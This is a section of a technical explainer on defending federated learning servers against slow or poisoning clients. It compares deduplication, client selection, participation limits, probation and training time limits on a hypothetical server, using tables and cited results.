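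A server can reject exact repeats by storing a hash, or short fingerprint, of every update. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of all 25,000 updates in 500 rounds take up 0.8 megabytes. By comparing hashes across all clients, the server can also catch two malicious clients that send the same update. It should treat a repeat under the same ticket as a harmless retry, because an honest phone may resend its update after losing its connection.

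Like any check for exact copies, this one fails if the attacker adds a little noise. It also misses a deferred upload, which is new to the server when it first arrives, and it can't work under secure aggregation.

### Random selection and limits on participation

If the server ignores punctuality when it selects clients, a client gains nothing by sending a placeholder, but training takes longer. Lai and colleagues measured this slowdown by varying the weight Oort gave to equal participation, relative to data and speed, while training a photo classifier.

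| Selection | Time to target accuracy | Final accuracy | Variance in rounds per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 hours | 57.3% | 0.39 |
| Oort, no weight on equal participation | 5.8 hours | 64.2% | 6.52 |
| Oort, 25% weight | 6.1 hours | 62.4% | 5.10 |
| Oort, 50% weight | 13.1 hours | 59.7% | 2.03 |
| Oort, 75% weight | 25.4 hours | 58.6% | 0.65 |
| Oort, 100% weight | 30.1 hours | 57.2% | 0.31 |

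For the same task, Lai and colleagues credit Oort with making rounds 3.2 times as fast and reducing their number by a factor of 1.8. Most of its advantage over random selection therefore came from faster rounds, which a punctual placeholder can exploit. An operator that chose random selection for security would lose this large advantage. A weight of 25 percent gives up much less of it but leaves participation almost as uneven as before.

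Random invitations also don't guarantee random participation. If the example server invites 65 clients and keeps the first 50 updates, it invites 6.5 malicious clients on average. If those clients are always among the first 50 to answer, they supply 13 percent of the updates it keeps, instead of 10 percent. A server can avoid this by averaging every update that meets a fixed deadline.

Limits on participation work best when selection is uneven. Oort stops favouring a client once it has been selected more than ten times, and TiFL gives each tier a fixed number of credits. If a client leaves and rejoins during a round, FeLiX bars it from the rest of that round. The invented server already gives each client about 25 turns in 500 rounds, so a limit of ten would rule out all 1,000 clients after 200 rounds. A limit of 35 would affect only about 2 percent of honest clients, but it would barely restrict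 an attacker.

Under such a limit, each placeholder uses up one of the attacker's turns. The limit should count accepted updates, not selections, or the slow phone would use up its turns without contributing anything. An attacker with many fake clients can get around the limit because each has its own allowance. The attacker can also save its turns for the end of training. Tolpegin and colleagues found that recognition of the targeted class was 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on pictures of clothing, when the last round included at least one malicious client.

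### Removal and probation

If the hypothetical server removed clients after one missed deadline, it would soon lose most of its honest clients. Phones in Google's system dropped out of 6 to 10 percent of rounds. At a 6 percent dropout rate, the chance that an honest phone completes 25 turns without a failure is 0.94²⁵, or 21 percent. The server would therefore remove about four in five honest phones over 25 turns, while a slow attacker could stay by sending a placeholder before each deadline.

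Removing a client only after three consecutive failures would exclude about 0.5 percent of ordinary phones, if failures are independent. The slow phone would still be removed after its third turn, but a slow attacker would hardly ever miss three turns in a row.

A probation period is a milder response. After a client misses a round, the server could accept its next two updates for inspection without adding them to the model. On average, the client would wait about 60 rounds, or two hours, before its updates counted again. This delays an attacker that goes silent while it computes, but not one that sends a placeholder. The server also has to examine what the client sends, because an attacker could use placeholders to end a probation that depends only on punctuality.

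Probation would also affect many honest clients. Garg and colleagues cite records from real systems in which only 15 to 50 percent of clients were available on average, so absence is normal. A phone in a very large network may get only one turn, and probation would waste that turn. The slow phone on the invented server would miss every deadline and never complete its probation.

*A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) proposes a related rule based on the content of updates. The server checks a client's whole record and its last ten turns, and selects the client less often if either contains too many suspicious updates. The check on recent turns is meant to catch an attacker that earns trust with good updates and then starts sending malicious ones, and because the whole record also counts, a client can't make up for a bad history with a few good updates.

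On the invented server, ten turns take about 200 rounds, or nearly seven hours, so the record would be slow to reflect a change. It would also depend on the detector's accuracy. Nakamura's free-rider detector wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of honest updates on CIFAR-10. At that rate, about one honest client in 15 would have three or more flags in its last ten turns. Selecting such clients less often does less harm than removing them. Every rule in this group also requires lasting identities, because an attacker that can enrol new clients freely can replace any that are removed or selected less often.

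### Using response times to help slow phones

Logged response times are a poor way to detect slow attackers, because placeholders and deferred uploads can arrive as promptly as honest updates. *FedAT* (2020) also points out that honest clients' response times may vary widely, so a server that sorts clients by speed can put them in the wrong tier.

The log is more useful for identifying honest phones that need to be given less work. Hard and colleagues tested a time limit on training, after which each client sends whatever it has learned. They set the limit so that three quarters of clients could finish one pass over their data. If the slow phone stops after 95 seconds, it completes 73 percent of its training and its update arrives after 115 seconds, just before the deadline.

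The server can also give weak phones a smaller model. Németh and colleagues describe Federated Dropout, which reduced client computation by a factor of 1.7 and upload size by a factor of 28. If the slow phone gained as much, it would train for 76 seconds and upload in less than one second. An attacker could pose as a weak phone to get the smaller model, but the 300-second attack would still take about 176 seconds if its computing time fell by the same factor.

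### The rules on the invented server

The table applies each rule separately to the 300-second attack and to the slow phone. The deferred upload comes from the earlier timeline, where the server happens to select the attacker's client again in round t+2.

| Rule | Poisoned update from faster hardware, 120 s | Replayed placeholder, 80 s | Deferred upload in round t+2 | Honest slow phone, 150 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
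| Deadline only | Counts | Counts | Counts | Misses every round |
| Removal after one missed deadline | Counts | Keeps its sender in | Counts if a placeholder covered round t | Loses its place at its first turn |
| Selection by speed, T = 120 s | Full speed factor | Full speed factor | Full speed factor if a placeholder covered round t | Speed factor of 0.64 |
| Tickets for round and version | Counts | Counts with a current ticket | Counts with a new ticket, not with the old one | Misses the round, but the server can file the update under it |
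| Refusal of exact repeats | Counts | Fails if unaltered | Counts the first time | No effect |
| Random selection | No extra turns | Earns no extra turns | No extra turns | Equal turns, but always late |
| Limit of 35 accepted updates | At most 35 | Uses up one of the 35 | At most 35 | No effect |
| Two-turn probation after a missed round | No effect | Avoids probation | Counts if a placeholder covered round t | Stays on probation |
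| Log of response times | Looks punctual | Looks normal | Looks normal | Shows that it needs a lighter task |
| Training limit of 95 s | No effect if the attacker ignores it | No effect | No effect | Counts, with 73% of its training |

No rule in the table stops an attacker with fast enough hardware, and none reliably stops a deferred upload. Removal, probation and selection by speed give the attacker a reason to send placeholders, and they penalise honest slow phones. Random selection with a training limit avoids both problems but slows training. Tickets and fingerprints add so little overhead that a server that sees individual updates could combine them with any of the other rules.
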